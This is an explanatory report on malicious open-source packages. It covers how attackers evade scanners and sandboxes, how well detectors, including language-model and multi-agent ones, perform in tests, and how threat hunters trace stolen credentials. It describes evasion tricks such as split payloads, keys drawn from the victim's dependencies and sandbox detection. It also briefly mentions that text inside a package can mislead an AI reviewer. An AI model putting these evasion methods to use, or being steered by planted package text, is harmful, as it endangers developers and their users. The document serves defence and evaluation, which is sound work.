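Suppose someone wants to know whether a new version of *paperdate*, the package that converts dates, is safe. They can read its code, run it in isolation, or look at who published it and what that person has published before.

Researchers call the first approach static analysis. A scanner typically compares the code with rules that describe suspicious features, such as an install script that downloads a program. This is fast and takes little computing power, but it works only if the harmful code is in the package, the scanner can read it, and someone has written a rule for it. Datadog, which makes the scanner GuardDog, acknowledges that such tools miss malicious packages when no rule covers the specific signs an attacker leaves. *CHASE* (2026) points out that static analysis also works poorly on code that a program assembles while it runs. That code does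 not exist yet when the scanner reads the files.

Human reviewers may miss malicious code because they usually check the source repository, which stays clean when an attacker uploads files straight to the registry. This happened in the March attack on LiteLLM and again in May 2026 with the Python package *durabletask*. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* found no commits that matched the malicious versions. The following month, another attacker bypassed code review to compromise at least 32 npm packages published under Red Hat's name, according to Unit 42.

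Dynamic analysis means installing and running a package in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the package does. In a typical result, reported in OSV's *MAL-2025-41298* (2025), an automatic sandbox flagged the npm package *image-memory* because it contacted a domain linked to malware and ran suspicious commands. A sandbox can reveal what unreadable code does, but only if the package behaves the same way there as on a developer's machine. For example, the tool that flagged *image-memory* ran only on Linux as of November 2025, so it could not test malware made for Windows, according to *Towards Classifying Benign And Malicious Packages Using Machine Learning* (2025).

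An inspector might check the age of the publisher's account, its earlier releases and the number of maintainers. *eDySec* (2026) notes that attackers can manipulate some of these details more easily than others. For example, an attacker can write a convincing description in minutes but has to wait years for a new account to age. These checks assume that an honest publisher will stay honest and still controls the account, so they fail when an attacker takes over a trusted account or pipeline. In August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generating tool. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance, a signed record of how and where a pipeline built the package.

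Many tools combine these methods. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors* (2026) lists scanners that read both code and publisher details, one that adds a sandbox, and a newer one that gives the code to a language model. Their accuracy in tests varies, but even an accurate tool can miss a package if the harmful part is somewhere it doesn't scan.

### Five patterns in Amazon's analysis

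AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (July 2026) describes five ways attackers are adapting to inspection. AWS has observed all five but does not say how often. It also sells security tools, so it has some interest in showing that simpler scanners are inadequate.

| What attackers do | Assumption that fails | Inspection it weakens |
|---|---|---|
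| Split the harmful behaviour across several packages | An inspector can judge each package by itself | Reading and running |
| Maintain a package honestly for months before attacking | A good record means the next release is safe | Judging the publisher |
| Fetch the harmful part later from outside | A package that is harmless today will stay harmless | Reading and running |
| Keep the decryption key out of the package | Anyone who has all the files can read all the code | Reading |
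| Stay quiet under analysis | A package does the same in a sandbox as on a real machine | Running |

Attackers can split an attack across several packages. One may hold encrypted data that looks like a settings file, another may hold the code to decrypt it, and a third, often published later, may hold the code that runs the result. To detect the attack, a scanner would have to examine the packages together, as a real project would install them, but few scanners could test every possible combination of packages on a registry.

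This trick is older than the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks. In 2024, Checkmarx found PyPI packages that targeted cryptocurrency wallets and kept their harmful code in dependencies. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, published an analyst's account of trying to identify a file in a Python package. The analyst tried to read it as ordinary Python code, then as a compiled program, and eventually asked for help. The file was encrypted, and the code to decrypt it was in other packages.

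For the second pattern, AWS cites the XZ Utils backdoor and the attacks on *debug*, *chalk* and Axios. XZ fits well, but in the other three cases, which AWS attributes to Sapphire Sleet with medium confidence, the attackers tricked an existing maintainer instead of earning trust themselves. An inspector who studied those accounts would have found an honest history, which makes the publisher's record even less helpful. Packages that start out harmless and turn malicious later may be less common. PyPI (2024) called one such case, *aiocpa*, "a relatively rare occurrence", though that was two years ago.

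A package can also depend on a file or server that the attacker controls. While that resource is harmless, the package passes inspection. When the attacker changes it, every installed copy can become malicious at once, with no new release to inspect. Microsoft (2026) found a version of this in 33 npm packages. They gathered information about developers' machines, and the attacker could switch them to a full attack by changing a setting on a server. The information gathering was already suspicious, so inspectors had something to find before any switch.

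Encryption makes static analysis harder. Attackers used to disguise code with simple encodings that an analyst could reverse. AWS now sees stronger encryption whose key comes from a server or the machine where the malware runs, so an analyst with every file in the package still can't read the harmful part. An unreadable block of data is suspicious, but many harmless packages contain images or compiled programs that a scanner can't easily interpret either.

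Some malware looks for signs of a real developer's machine and does nothing if it doesn't find them. AWS writes that a clean sandbox result "often tells you more about how convincing your environment looks" than about whether the package is safe. The harmful code in *typo-crypto*, an npm package that Sapphire Sleet altered in March 2025, also stayed inactive unless the package received an input that began with a chosen value. AWS found it a year later while investigating the Axios attack. Few people had downloaded the package, and AWS thinks the group was using it to test its methods.

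Malware can evade some sandboxes by not running until a program uses the package. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes an imitation of *sorted-btree*, a library for keeping data in order. The malware started when a program stored an item, and later deleted its own files to hide its activity. A sandbox that installed the package without storing anything would have missed it.

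Attackers were using this method before npm 12 limited install scripts, though Checkmarx saw it as a response to those limits. The attacker first uploaded *indexed-btree* on June 18, before npm 12 came out, and the wallet packages from 2024 also waited for a program to call them. The limits may encourage more attackers to use the method.

### The PyPI packages that used other dependencies as keys

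A recent campaign on PyPI combined several of these patterns. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Island found eight packages, published in four waves since September 25, 2026.

The latest pair, *mailreader* and *confext*, came from different accounts. *mailreader* contains a working tool for reading email and a pickle file disguised as settings. As with a malicious model, loading that file can run code. But the code that loads it is in *confext*, which looks like a general tool for reading settings and contains no harmful data.

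The malware decrypts its main payload only if the program has already loaded a component of *requests*, a popular library for communicating with websites. It derives the decryption key from the component's name. A developer building a web service may well load *requests* before *mailreader*, but a sandbox that tests *mailreader* alone will not.

An inspector could therefore follow normal practice and still miss the attack. They would see a call to a settings tool in *mailreader*'s code and an ordinary-looking settings tool in *confext*'s, and if they ran *mailreader*, they would get a working email reader. Testing the packages inside a realistic project would be more likely to expose the attack, because the project would probably supply the missing dependency. Island says attackers have tied malware to a victim's machine before, but that it had not seen anyone use the victim's other dependencies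 as the key.

Splitting the malware also helps it survive a takedown. If PyPI removed only *mailreader*, the attacker could pair *confext* with another useful-looking package.

### MALFEX stayed on npm for more than two years

Some packages survive for a long time with simpler methods. The MALFEX campaign seems to be the work of one person, who began publishing on npm in August 2023. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) lists eight packages aimed at Windows users, one of which, *function-flag*, accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads.

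The package *function-flag* first appeared in July 2024. It had an install script, which is one of the first things scanners normally check. In the latest version, the script seemed only to draw decorative text, but choosing a particular font started a hidden download. The attacker made little effort to hide who was responsible. The package's description said that the "Malfex team" had created it "with a lot of love and dedication" and named the team's owner. A related package, *function-color*, contained no malware but listed *function-flag* as a dependency.

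It is hard to know why *function-flag* lasted so long, but the most likely reason is that few people were looking at it. It averages about 1,400 downloads a month, a tiny fraction of Axios's, and some of its downloads probably came from automated systems. Its malware also targeted Windows, so a Linux sandbox would have been a poor place to test it.

In September 2026 the attacker tried a method closer to Amazon's first pattern. According to The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026), three packages worked together without an install script. *cdn-img-fetch* downloaded an image containing encrypted data, *img-to-native* decrypted the data, and *native-runner* ran the result.

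npm removed *img-to-native* and *native-runner* after only two days, much sooner than *function-flag*. So the more elaborate design did not last longer, perhaps because researchers were already investigating the campaign. Ahmed (2026), in *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data*, reported on their findings on September 30.

But npm left *cdn-img-fetch* in place until October 8. On September 30 the attacker published replacements for the two missing packages, and one of them used a file from *cdn-img-fetch*. Island described the same problem on PyPI, where removing only some parts of an attack lets the attacker reuse the rest. Even a simple check of the publisher's name would have flagged another package, *imgdecode*, which came from an account called "malfexteste8". It was still available on October 17, more than two weeks after the campaign's name had appeared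 in the press.

### What AI adds

Attackers could use all of these techniques without AI. AI's biggest effect is on how the package looks. Many malicious packages used to be recognizable by their broken language, thin documentation or obviously copied code. AWS says that attackers can now generate thousands of lines of fluent code, with documentation and a believable history of changes, and hide a backdoor inside. *CHASE* similarly warns that scanners that rely on package descriptions are less dependable when AI can write plausible ones. An attacker's lookalike of *paperdate* might have clearer instructions than Ines's original.

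AI also makes it easier to produce many versions of the same malicious package. Many scanners look for a fixed signature, such as a file's hash or distinctive code from a known attack. Attackers have long had programs that change a file just enough to alter its hash. A language model can go further by changing names and reorganising the code in each copy, which may leave no distinctive code for a signature to match.

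For both effects, AWS describes only what attackers "can" do. It gives no example of a package that escaped detection this way and doesn't measure how many do, so its evidence is weaker here than for the five patterns. Text inside a package can also mislead an AI reviewer, and AWS expects attackers to exploit this more often.

So far, many attackers don't seem to make every copy of their malware different. ReversingLabs named PromptMink, the malware that a coding agent helped add to a cryptocurrency project, partly for its persistent use of AI-generated code. Yet its samples looked alike even when they were in different programming languages. The npm packages that OpenSourceMalware analysed in August 2026 all delivered the same kind of malware. In 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments*, Sonatype found large batches of packages with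 similar names and shared code, which attackers quickly replaced after each removal.

This evidence is biased toward attackers who reuse code, because researchers can link packages more easily when they share code. An attacker who varies every copy may look like many unrelated attackers or escape notice. Still, if a registry takes hours to remove a package and an attacker needs only minutes to publish another, the attacker has little reason to make each one unique.

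### Popular packages give attackers away

Google's Vanderlee and Carrera describe open-source compromises as "noisy once enabled" and say that people often discover them much faster than attacks on software vendors. For example, npm removed the malicious Axios versions within hours, whereas intruders controlled the update servers for the text editor Notepad++ from June to December 2025.

A popular package reaches thousands of machines within minutes, and some of their owners will investigate anything odd. An attacker who breaks into a vendor can instead send the malicious update to a few chosen victims, so fewer people have a chance to notice. In the March attack on LiteLLM, PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, and 13 people eventually used PyPI's reporting button. The malware caused crashes, which made it easier to notice.

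PyPI also removes malware faster than it used to, cutting the time it stays available from months and days to hours and minutes (PyPI, 2024). In 2025 it handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply chain attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week.

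Those figures make detection look better than it is. PyPI's four hours are counted from when somebody reports the malware, so they leave out any time it went unnoticed. On npm, *function-flag* could have gone undetected for two years and still counted as a quick removal by that measure. The figures also exclude undiscovered attacks.

Even when a malicious package is discovered quickly, it may already have spread widely. AWS cites an estimate by Wiz that the attack on *debug* and *chalk* affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

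Google and Amazon are mostly describing different stages of an attack. Before anyone uses a package, a careful attacker has the advantage because inspectors have to guess what the package will do in thousands of projects. Once a popular package starts stealing credentials, defenders are more likely to catch it. The hardest attacks to detect are those that affect few machines after release, such as a package with few users or malware that activates only on chosen machines. For these, defenders may have to wait until the harmful code runs on a victim's computer, where starting a program or contacting a server can leave a record.

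## How well do malicious-package detectors perform in tests?

PyPI began testing its own malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scanner raised too many false alarms. Researchers have since published many detectors, and some score above 95% in tests. Even accurate scores can be a poor guide to how a detector would perform on a real registry, mainly because so few packages there are malicious.

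### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of malicious packages that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged packages that are malicious. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless packages that the detector flags. Many papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is high only when both are high.

Suppose developers upload 100,000 new releases, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 95 malicious releases and 999 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged releases that are malicious, is about 9%. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, it would flag about 100 harmless releases, and its precision would rise to about 49%.

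Suppose a researcher tests the first detector, with its 1% false-positive rate, on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless packages. It flags 950 malicious packages and ten harmless ones, so its precision is 99%. Its precision is higher here because malicious packages are far more common in the test than among the 100,000 releases. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead even more. A program that called all 100,000 releases harmless would be 99.9% accurate but would detect no malicious packages.

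Real data show the same effect. Montaruli and colleagues collected 122,398 releases from PyPI over 80 days in late 2024, and 354 of them, or about one in 350, were malicious. At a 1% false-positive rate, their basic detector found 242 of the malicious releases and raised 1,210 false alarms, so only 17% of the releases it flagged were malicious (its precision).

### Eleven npm detectors on the same packages

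*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors* compared 11 tools, some of them in several versions, on 6,420 malicious releases and 7,288 harmless packages. The malicious releases came from earlier research collections and from copies of npm that still held packages npm had removed. Three experts reviewed 7,787 candidates and rejected 1,367 of them, more than one in six, as not malicious. Any earlier study that used those collections without a similar review probably counted some correct verdicts as errors.

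The table shows six of the tools. The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts, and the last applies each tool's results to the example of 100 malicious releases in 100,000.

| Tool | How it decides | Recall | Precision in the test | False-positive rate | Precision in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 94% | 98% | 1.5% | 6% |
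| GuardDog | Rules, some of which trace where data goes | 90% | 97% | 2.5% | 4% |
| SAP (decision tree) | Statistics learned from past packages | 66% | 99.9% | 0.07% | 49% |
| GENIE | Strict rules about where data goes | 46% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 32% |
| SocketAI (rebuilt) | A language model judges the code alone | 44% | 98% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Packj (static) | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 99% | 50% | 86% | 0.1% |

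IntelGuard had the best F1 score, but most of its alarms would be false on a registry where one release in 1,000 is malicious. The 6% precision estimate might be somewhat low, because the harmless packages in the test were popular ones, which tend to cause more false alarms. SAP and GENIE look best in the last column, but those estimates are rough because each tool raised fewer than ten false alarms. They also missed a third to a half of the malware.

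The tools have trouble because malicious and harmless packages use the same functions. Both an ordinary build tool and a program that gives an attacker remote control may run a system command, and Packj flags both. GENIE's rule for detecting theft of system information requires a package to send at least three kinds of information to the same web address, so it misses simpler thefts. SAP was trained on only 102 malicious packages and detects little that doesn't resemble them.

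Some tools also missed attacks because they read only JavaScript files. In 21% of the malicious releases, the whole attack was in the install commands in the package's settings file, which these tools did not check.

GuardDog's good result may not last. Two of its 22 rules produced more than 90% of its detections, and one of them looks for suspicious install scripts, which 72% of the malicious releases used. Now that npm 12 turns install scripts off by default, attackers have a reason to put their code elsewhere. GuardDog detected only 7% of the releases that assembled and ran code at runtime.

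Detection rates for the tools that learn from examples varied widely with the age of the malware. SAP's decision tree detected 87% of malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. The researchers found that malware had become shorter and plainer, so it looked more like ordinary code, while SAP's tree relied on scrambled text as a warning sign. GuardDog's detection rate also fell for a time, then recovered to 91% after its maintainers updated the rules. IntelGuard stayed above 91% for every period from 2021 onward.

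IntelGuard and SocketAI used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher. SocketAI prompts the model to critique its initial findings, which often led it to reject correct ones, and SocketAI reads at most 20 files per package. IntelGuard first gives the model similar examples from a library based on more than 8,000 threat reports. The library and the test both draw on publicly known attacks, so they may overlap, which would give IntelGuard an advantage.

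In the npm comparison, SocketAI's F1 score was 61%, far below GuardDog's 93%. The researchers had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so Socket's commercial service may do better. *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) reports that SocketAI's inventors had found much stronger results, with language models beating traditional static tools by 16% in precision and 9% in F1.

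Using two tools together helps only if they make different mistakes. When the researchers counted an alarm from either GuardDog or Packj, Packj added 665 correct detections and 6,015 false alarms to GuardDog's results. When they required both GuardDog and IntelGuard to flag a package, recall fell to 86% and the false-positive rate fell to about 0.4%. In the example of 100,000 releases, that would raise precision to about 18%, three times IntelGuard's precision alone.

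### Language models do best on small packages

In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with five prompt styles. They assembled 4,070 packages but, to limit the cost, measured detection on one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages.

Average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.40 for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. Most of the errors were false alarms. In 51% of the combinations of model, prompt and settings, more than half of the alarms were wrong, while only 1.6% of the combinations missed more than half of the malicious packages. Adding examples to the prompt lowered the average F1 score from 0.74 to 0.23. Qwen3 Coder's score went from 0 to 1 on the same prompt when the researchers changed only how much randomness they allowed in its answers.

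Four models had a perfect score in at least one configuration. But the test had only ten malicious packages, so each miss lowers recall by ten points. A model that raised no false alarms on the 93 harmless packages could still have an actual false-positive rate of about 3%, which would mean roughly 3,000 false alarms on 100,000 releases.

Ryan and colleagues also asked the models to explain why each of 370 malicious packages was malicious by choosing from 47 warning signs. The models missed 59% of the signs that were present and often reported signs that were absent. They were better at identifying visible code patterns, such as a command to the operating system, than signs that require outside knowledge, such as a package name that imitates a popular one. Reviewers should therefore be careful with a model's explanation even when its alarm is correct.

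The test was also easier than real use because none of the harmless packages had more than 260 lines of code. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of package size in *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection*. The open model Qwen3-14b found 92% of malicious packages with less than 5 kilobytes of Python code but only 58% of larger ones. It found 35% of those that were at least 700 kilobytes. The researchers had to cut off code that was too long for the model, which sometimes removed the malicious part.

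Attackers can exploit this limit. In June 2026, an attacker compromised *ai-sdk-ollama*, a package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads, and put malware in a 4.5-megabyte file, too large for many models to read at once. In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) found that existing scanning methods analysed only 69–86% of 512 large JavaScript files. Their tool decodes hidden code and removes irrelevant parts before a model reads the file. It raised the share analysed to at least 98.8% and reduced the share of malware missed by up to 18.6 percentage points. All four researchers are affiliated with Socket, which sells a package scanner, but the problem they describe fits what Gao and colleagues found independently.

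### CHASE, a team of AI agents

*CHASE* takes a different approach, in which several AI agents investigate a package together:

1. A supervisor agent reads the code and plans the investigation.
2. One worker agent decodes hidden text and can run pieces of code in isolation.
3. Another worker downloads what the code would download, searches the web and checks addresses on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security companies.
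4. The supervisor revises the plan as results come in, then writes a report with a verdict.

The researchers tested CHASE on 500 known malicious Python packages and 2,500 harmless ones that had recently appeared on PyPI. It flagged 492 of the malicious packages on the first attempt. The other eight exceeded a 20-minute limit, but CHASE classified them correctly on a second attempt. It raised two false alarms among the 2,475 harmless packages it finished (0.08%). On the same packages, GuardDog caught 85% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones.

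A false-alarm rate of 0.08% would give CHASE a precision of about 55% in the example of 100,000 releases. But two false alarms are too few for a firm estimate. The true rate could be about 0.3%, which would lower precision to about 25%, still much better than most of the npm tools.

The recall figure is harder to trust because all 500 malicious packages came from a public collection, so CHASE could sometimes look up existing evidence against them. In the researchers' example, it decoded a hidden web address and found on VirusTotal that seven companies had already flagged the address. A package uploaded ten minutes ago would have no such record. Repeating the test without the lookups would show how much they helped.

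CHASE also reads only the installation file, the file Python runs when a program loads the package, and any files that this second file loads. An earlier study found that 87.6% of malicious packages started their attack in one of the first two files. But of the 92 malicious packages that Montaruli and colleagues' detector flagged in spring 2025, 38 had their malicious code in other files, which CHASE might never open.

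CHASE takes a median of four and a half minutes per package, or less than 30 seconds each when it analyses ten at once. Its designers suggest using a faster scanner first and sending CHASE only the suspicious packages.

### Why published scores are too high

GuardDog's results varied widely between tests. On npm, it had 90% recall with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. In the CHASE test, it had 85% recall with a false-positive rate of 8%. When Montaruli and colleagues capped the false-positive rate at 1%, it found less than 7% of the malicious Python packages. The different packages and rules for npm and Python explain some of this variation, but a buyer who saw only one of these results would have a very poor idea of how well the tool performs.

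Duplication is a common flaw in these tests because attackers often upload the same malware under many names. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found only 2,283 different pieces of malicious code in 8,543 malicious Python packages. Researchers usually develop a detector on most of their packages and test it on the rest. If copies of the same malware end up in both groups, the detector can get a high score by recognising code it has already seen. Guo and colleagues kept 20% of their packages for testing, and their detector, PyGuard, reached 99.5% accuracy. But the test set was also about half malicious, so that score is a poor guide to precision on a registry.

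Researchers can reduce this problem by removing near-copies before they split the packages into training and test sets, as *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) did. They can also train a detector on older malware and test it on newer malware, which is closer to real use. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) tried this with a program that sorts ordinary malware, not packages, into families. The program's accuracy was 45% with a random split and 21% with a split by date. The test set in the split by date had fewer near-copies and newer malware, and the drop reflects both differences.

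Language models could have a similar advantage if they saw the test malware during training. *MalTotal* (2026) checked this by comparing scores on packages from before and after the release of two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Scores were only slightly higher on the older packages, so memorization seems to explain little of that system's success.

Montaruli and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of the gap between tests and real use. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, their basic detector found 95% of malicious packages in a standard test collection but only 68% in live PyPI releases from late 2024. The true figure for the live releases may be lower, because malicious packages that everyone missed are not counted. Adding the late-2024 releases to the training data raised their improved detector's recall on releases from spring 2025 from 71% to 83%.

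Another test examined whether the detector still worked when an attacker deliberately changed the code. A program rewrote each malicious package without changing its behaviour, for example by encoding text, renaming functions and adding useless code. It repeatedly tried combinations of these changes to make the detector less likely to flag the package. The detector's recall fell from 95% to 24%.

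After retraining on examples of such packages, the detector found 87% of newly altered ones. The new test used the same kinds of changes as the training, so it doesn't show how well the detector handles other kinds. On the live releases from late 2024, the retrained detector found 246 malicious packages, compared with 242 before retraining. Only about a quarter of the malicious packages that either version found used these disguises, and 80% of the malware in the npm comparison showed no evasion. For now, rare malware and old test data probably distort published scores more than disguised code does. That could change quickly if registries began to block simple malware, because attackers would then have a reason to disguise it.

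### A registry and a company need different settings

The example of 100,000 releases was based on the optimistic assumption that the detector could lower its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and still find 95% of the malware. Real detectors usually give each package a score, and the user chooses how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms but misses more malware. Montaruli and colleagues measured this tradeoff on 91,949 PyPI releases from 37 days in spring 2025, of which they counted 216 as malicious.

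| False-positive rate allowed | Malicious releases found (of 216) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% |

In an earlier study, PyPI's maintainers said they could spend about 20 minutes a week on alarms, at roughly a minute each. The 0.1% setting fits that limit, with about 15 false alarms a week, but it misses 124 of the 216 malicious releases. The 1% setting would catch almost twice as many malicious releases as the 0.1% setting, but its false alarms would take about two and a half hours a week to check. If a minute per alarm is realistic, the extra time seems worthwhile for a registry with a full-time safety employee.

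A company has fewer packages to watch and can accept a much higher false-positive rate. Montaruli and colleagues worked with a large software company that used 584 Python packages in some of its products, and those packages had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days. At the 10% setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms, just over one a day. That is only about 3% of the releases, probably because established packages look less suspicious than the average new upload.

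None of the company's packages came under attack during those weeks, so this part of the study measured the workload but not the recall. At the same setting, the detector found 91% of the malicious releases on PyPI as a whole. It may not do as well on a trusted package that an attacker has taken over, where a small amount of malicious code may be surrounded by thousands of lines of legitimate code.

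### What the tests leave out

None of these studies seems to have measured how well detectors find AI-written malware. Some of the samples may well be AI-written, but without labels nobody can compare them with the rest. The closest substitute is Montaruli and colleagues' rewriting test, since a language model could make similar changes. It suggests that detectors relying on how code looks could lose most of their recall, although the rewriting program had the advantage of testing its changes against the detector as it went.

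The tests also score detectors on one package at a time, but an attack can be split across packages. In the attack that used *mailreader* and *confext*, one package held the hidden data and the other held the code to load it. To include *confext* in a test, a tester would first have to decide whether it counts as malicious. If the tester labeled it harmless, a detector that did the same would be scored as correct but could still miss the attack.

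These package tests also leave out the strongest models of late 2026. The npm comparison used GPT-4.1 mini, and even the newest models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash in *CASHEWS*, are not among the strongest. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) tested more capable models on a related problem, add-ons for AI agents. Five models from Anthropic and Google had overall F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.95. But on 44 real malicious add-ons, recall was 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64% for the more powerful Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for Gemini 3 Pro. The ranking could easily change because the sample is so small, but a more capable model is apparently not always a better detector.

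It is therefore unclear whether AI has so far helped attackers or defenders more. A better test would run detectors on releases in the order they were uploaded, with malicious ones as rare as they are on a registry. It would include altered and AI-written malware, run related packages together and prevent detectors from looking up known answers.

A company can run a detector on its own packages for a month, as Montaruli and colleagues did, to learn how many false alarms to expect. The trial can't measure recall unless an attack occurs during it, so the company still needs to watch what packages do after they pass the scan.

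## How do threat hunters find an attack that raised no alarm?

A malicious package that passes every scan still has to act on the victim's machine, for example by reading a key, contacting a server or starting another program. Harmless packages do these things too, so security software often records them without raising an alarm. Threat hunters search the records for combinations of these actions that are hard to explain as ordinary work.

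### The hunting cycle

Bianco, in *Introducing the PEAK Threat Hunting Framework*, describes a method from Splunk, a company that makes software for searching logs. PEAK stands for "Prepare, Execute, and Act with Knowledge". In practice, a hunt usually goes like this:

1. The hunter forms a hypothesis that the records could contradict. "Someone may have attacked a supplier" is too vague. "A build machine ran a package that stole credentials" tells the hunter where to look and what to look for.
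2. The hunter works out what else must have happened if the hypothesis is true, and which telemetry would have recorded it.
3. The hunter searches that telemetry, usually starting with a broad query and narrowing it.
4. The hunter examines each lead and tries to find an innocent explanation.
5. The hunter writes down the result and, if possible, turns the search into a rule that runs automatically.

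In the PEAK framework, the first two steps belong to the Prepare phase, the next two to Execute and the last to Act. If hunters skip the last step, someone has to repeat the same search by hand next month.

PEAK also includes baseline hunts, in which hunters establish what is normal and then look for departures from it, and similar hunts that use machine learning. A hunt for stolen credentials usually needs a baseline even if it starts from a hypothesis, because a hunter can't pick out an unusual domain without knowing which domains the build machines usually contact.

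Threat hunters can form a good hypothesis by asking what the intruder has to do next. CrowdStrike gives an example from outside the supply chain, in which a criminal group phones employees and tricks them into logging in on a fake page. Security teams can't detect the call, but the group has to register its own device for login codes to keep its access. In February 2026, CrowdStrike's hunters noticed such a registration four minutes after the group captured an employee's password, and the customer had shut the intruders out by minute 19. In a supply chain attack, the thief likewise has to collect the customer's keys, send them somewhere and use them.

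### How teams hunt in practice

Many threat hunting teams don't follow a defined method. The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, surveyed 500 practitioners and leaders in 2026. *Data Overtakes Skills as Top Threat Hunting Challenge, SANS Study Find* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 37% of hunting programmes used a formally defined method, down from 51% in 2024, while 39% improvised. Josh Lemon, who wrote the survey, thinks staffing is the likely reason, since a short-staffed team runs whatever hunt its available analyst can manage.

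Half of the respondents named the quality or quantity of their data as a barrier, up from 41% in 2025 and 34% in 2023. A shortage of skilled staff was second at 45%, down from 61% a year earlier. Respondents evidently chose several barriers, since the percentages for the six add up to about 250%. The figures therefore don't show that data was the "biggest" barrier for half of those surveyed, although both news accounts describe it that way.

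Only 40% of programmes formally measured whether their hunting worked, down from 64% in 2024 and 51% in 2025 (SANS, 2025). Pogorelec (2026), in *Half of threat hunters say bad data is their biggest problem*, adds that 11% said hunting had improved their security by at least half, compared with 47% in 2022. Hunting may have become less effective, or teams that stopped measuring may have stopped noticing its results. Lemon leans towards the second explanation. All these figures are self-assessments, so they are better evidence of how teams work than of how many attacks they find.

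Companies can also pay another company to hunt for them. Each day, CrowdStrike's hunting team, OverWatch, analyses 7 trillion events, which produce more than 14 million leads. It sends customers about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year. That is roughly one for every 140,000 leads, so software has to sort nearly all the leads before a person sees any. CrowdStrike can't count the attacks that this process misses.

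### A worked hunt for stolen credentials

Suppose the clinic firm's hunter wants to test whether a build machine ran a package that stole credentials. CrowdStrike has published a useful model of such an attack by TeamPCP. The model combines several intrusions, so it shows how these attacks tend to unfold rather than what happened to any one victim.

In the model, TeamPCP first alters a package at the supplier, where CrowdStrike can't see it. When a customer's machine runs the package, the malware searches for credentials and contacts suspicious domains within seconds. Within minutes, someone tests what the stolen keys allow in the customer's cloud account, then continues the attack using the cloud provider's own command-line and web tools.

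The table turns this into a list of things to look for.

| What happened | Record that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A package manager started a command shell | Process records from the build machine | The package compiles code or prepares files during installation |
| A program started by that shell read credential files | File-access records from the same machine | A later step needs the key to release the software |
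| The machine contacted a new domain | DNS or network records | A supplier moved its downloads to a new address |
| Someone used one of the keys from an unfamiliar place | The cloud provider's audit log | The firm added a build machine, or an employee is travelling |
| A new repository appeared in the firm's GitHub account | GitHub's audit log | A developer started a project or ran a test |

The steps and their order can vary. In the Trivy attack, a pipeline component ran the malicious code, so a search limited to package managers would have missed it. The malware created a repository only if it couldn't send the stolen data to its own server, so the step in the last row may come before the cloud activity or not happen at all.

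Each event alone is weak evidence, so the hunter looks for jobs with several. For example, the firm might have run 2,000 build jobs last week. In 1,400 of them, a package manager started a shell, and 300 of those also read a file containing a cloud key. Only six of the 300 then contacted a domain that no build had contacted in the previous three months, which is few enough for one person to examine.

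Five of the six are runs of the same job, which downloads a tool from a supplier that recently changed its web address. In the sixth, a program read the cloud key and sent data to an unknown domain two seconds later. The hunter checks that the same chain of processes read the key and sent the data, because one step in a job might legitimately read a key while an unrelated step downloads a file.

The hunter then lists every key that the sixth job could read and searches the cloud audit log for each one. An intruder with a new key often begins by finding out what it can do. In the May 2026 theft of access to AI models, the intruder first asked the cloud service for details of the account, then made trial requests that tested the key's permissions without performing any actions. Ordinary deployment tools make similar requests, so the hunter should also check where the requests came from. If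 a key that has only been used from the firm's build system is suddenly used from a rented server abroad, an innocent explanation is much less likely.

Even if the log shows no misuse, a thief may still have the key. TeamPCP sold some of its stolen credentials, so a buyer might use the key weeks later. The hunter already has enough evidence to call in the response team without waiting for misuse to appear in the cloud.

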